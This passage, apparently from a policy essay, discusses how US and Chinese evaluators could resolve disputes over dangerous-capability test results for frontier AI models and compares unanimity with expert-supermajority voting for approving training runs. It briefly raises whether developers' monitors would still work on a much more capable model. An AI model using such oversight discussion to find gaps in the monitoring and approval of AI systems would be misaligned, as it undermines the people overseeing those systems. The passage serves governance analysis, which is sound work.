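The Americans record 12 successes in 40 attempts, with an interval of about 17 to 47 percent, so the model passes. The Chinese team writes a better scaffold and records 18 in 40, with an interval of about 29 to 62 percent, so the model fails. Pooling the results would be a mistake, because the ceiling concerns what a skilled attacker could get out of the model, and averaging in a weaker method understates that. The pooled result would be 30 in 80, with an interval of about 27 to 49 percent, and the model would just pass.

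The evaluators should instead exchange methods, and the American team runs another 40 attempts with the Chinese scaffold:

- If it succeeds 20 times, the two teams together have 38 successes in 80 attempts with the better scaffold. The interval is about 36 to 59 percent and the model fails. The first American result was low because of the method.
- If it succeeds 9 times, the total is 27 in 80. The upper end is about 45 percent and the model passes. The first Chinese result was probably high by chance.

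Either way, the evaluators settle the dispute with data, and both would have to agree on the size of the extra round beforehand.

Other disagreements are about judgement. The Chinese evaluator might accept the score but doubt that the developer's monitors will still work on a model at 3C. More attempts with the model at C could not answer that, so the joint panel would have to decide. It would also have to consider each country's motives. If an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese company, China gains from every month of delay and the United States gains from a quick approval.

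One useful safeguard is to make every accepted objection a precedent. If China successfully argues that the monitors are inadequate, Chinese developers must meet the same standard at their next gate. A government will then hesitate to raise an objection that its own companies could not satisfy. This works less well when one country is far ahead, because the country behind may not reach the same gate for years.

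### What unanimity protects and what it blocks

One informal proposal sets two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, inspectors with no ties to the developer watch each run and can pause it. Above the higher one, the rules forbid training unless a supermajority of an expert board finds the developer's safety mechanisms adequate and the representatives of every party to the agreement consent.

The experts vote on whether the run is safe, and the parties vote on whether they can accept it. To see why the number of voters matters, suppose each voter independently rejects a sound application 10 percent of the time and accepts a dangerous one 20 percent of the time.

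| Voting rule | Sound application refused | Dangerous application approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, unanimous | 19% | 4% |
| Five parties, unanimous | 41% | 0.03% |
| Ten parties, unanimous | 65% | almost never |
| Nine experts, six votes needed | 0.8% | 0.3% |

If everyone votes honestly, a supermajority of experts does better on wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals combined than any of the unanimous votes. But the experts' errors on dangerous applications would not be independent, because everyone reads the same file. If 5 percent of dangerous applications would fool any expert, adding voters cannot reduce wrongful approvals below 5 percent. Under unanimity, each new member makes wrongful refusals more likely, while most of the apparent gain in safety may not be real.

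Unanimity also prevents a majority from approving a step that one country thinks threatens its survival. A country that lost such a vote might leave the agreement and build its own model, which would be worse than a delay. And under unanimity, no government can push through its own company's application after capturing its national evaluator.

Requiring every party's consent to certify a gate lets any one of them demand something unrelated in return, such as access to chips. A party that is behind can also block a step just because it would widen the gap. In the long run, countries that benefit from AI might abandon an agreement that never allows progress.

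The informal proposal softens the unanimity requirement by raising both thresholds slightly every day, so unanimity applies only to runs beyond the current limit. The expert board can also vote to lower the limit quickly when algorithms improve. With stepwise gates, the limit rises only when someone approves a step, so a unanimity rule would let one party freeze the programme. Automatic increases would avoid that, but they would go ahead even if nobody had shown that the next model was safe.

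A better compromise for a ladder is to require unanimity for the rules and a supermajority for each application. All parties would have to agree on the ceilings, the safety margin and the total risk budget before the first gate. A board of experts would then decide whether each application met these rules, and any party could suspend an approval for up to 90 days to present a specific flaw. To keep the step closed after that, that party would have to persuade enough board members to break the supermajority. Lowering the limit in an emergency should take fewer votes than raising it.

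The United States and China might still insist on a permanent veto over each step, as the MIRI draft would in effect give them. With only two countries holding a veto, the drawbacks are tolerable, and neither could be forced to honour an approval it rejected anyway. Extending the veto to every member would be much harder to justify. Smaller countries could instead nominate experts to the board, where their evaluators' results would count as much as anyone else's.
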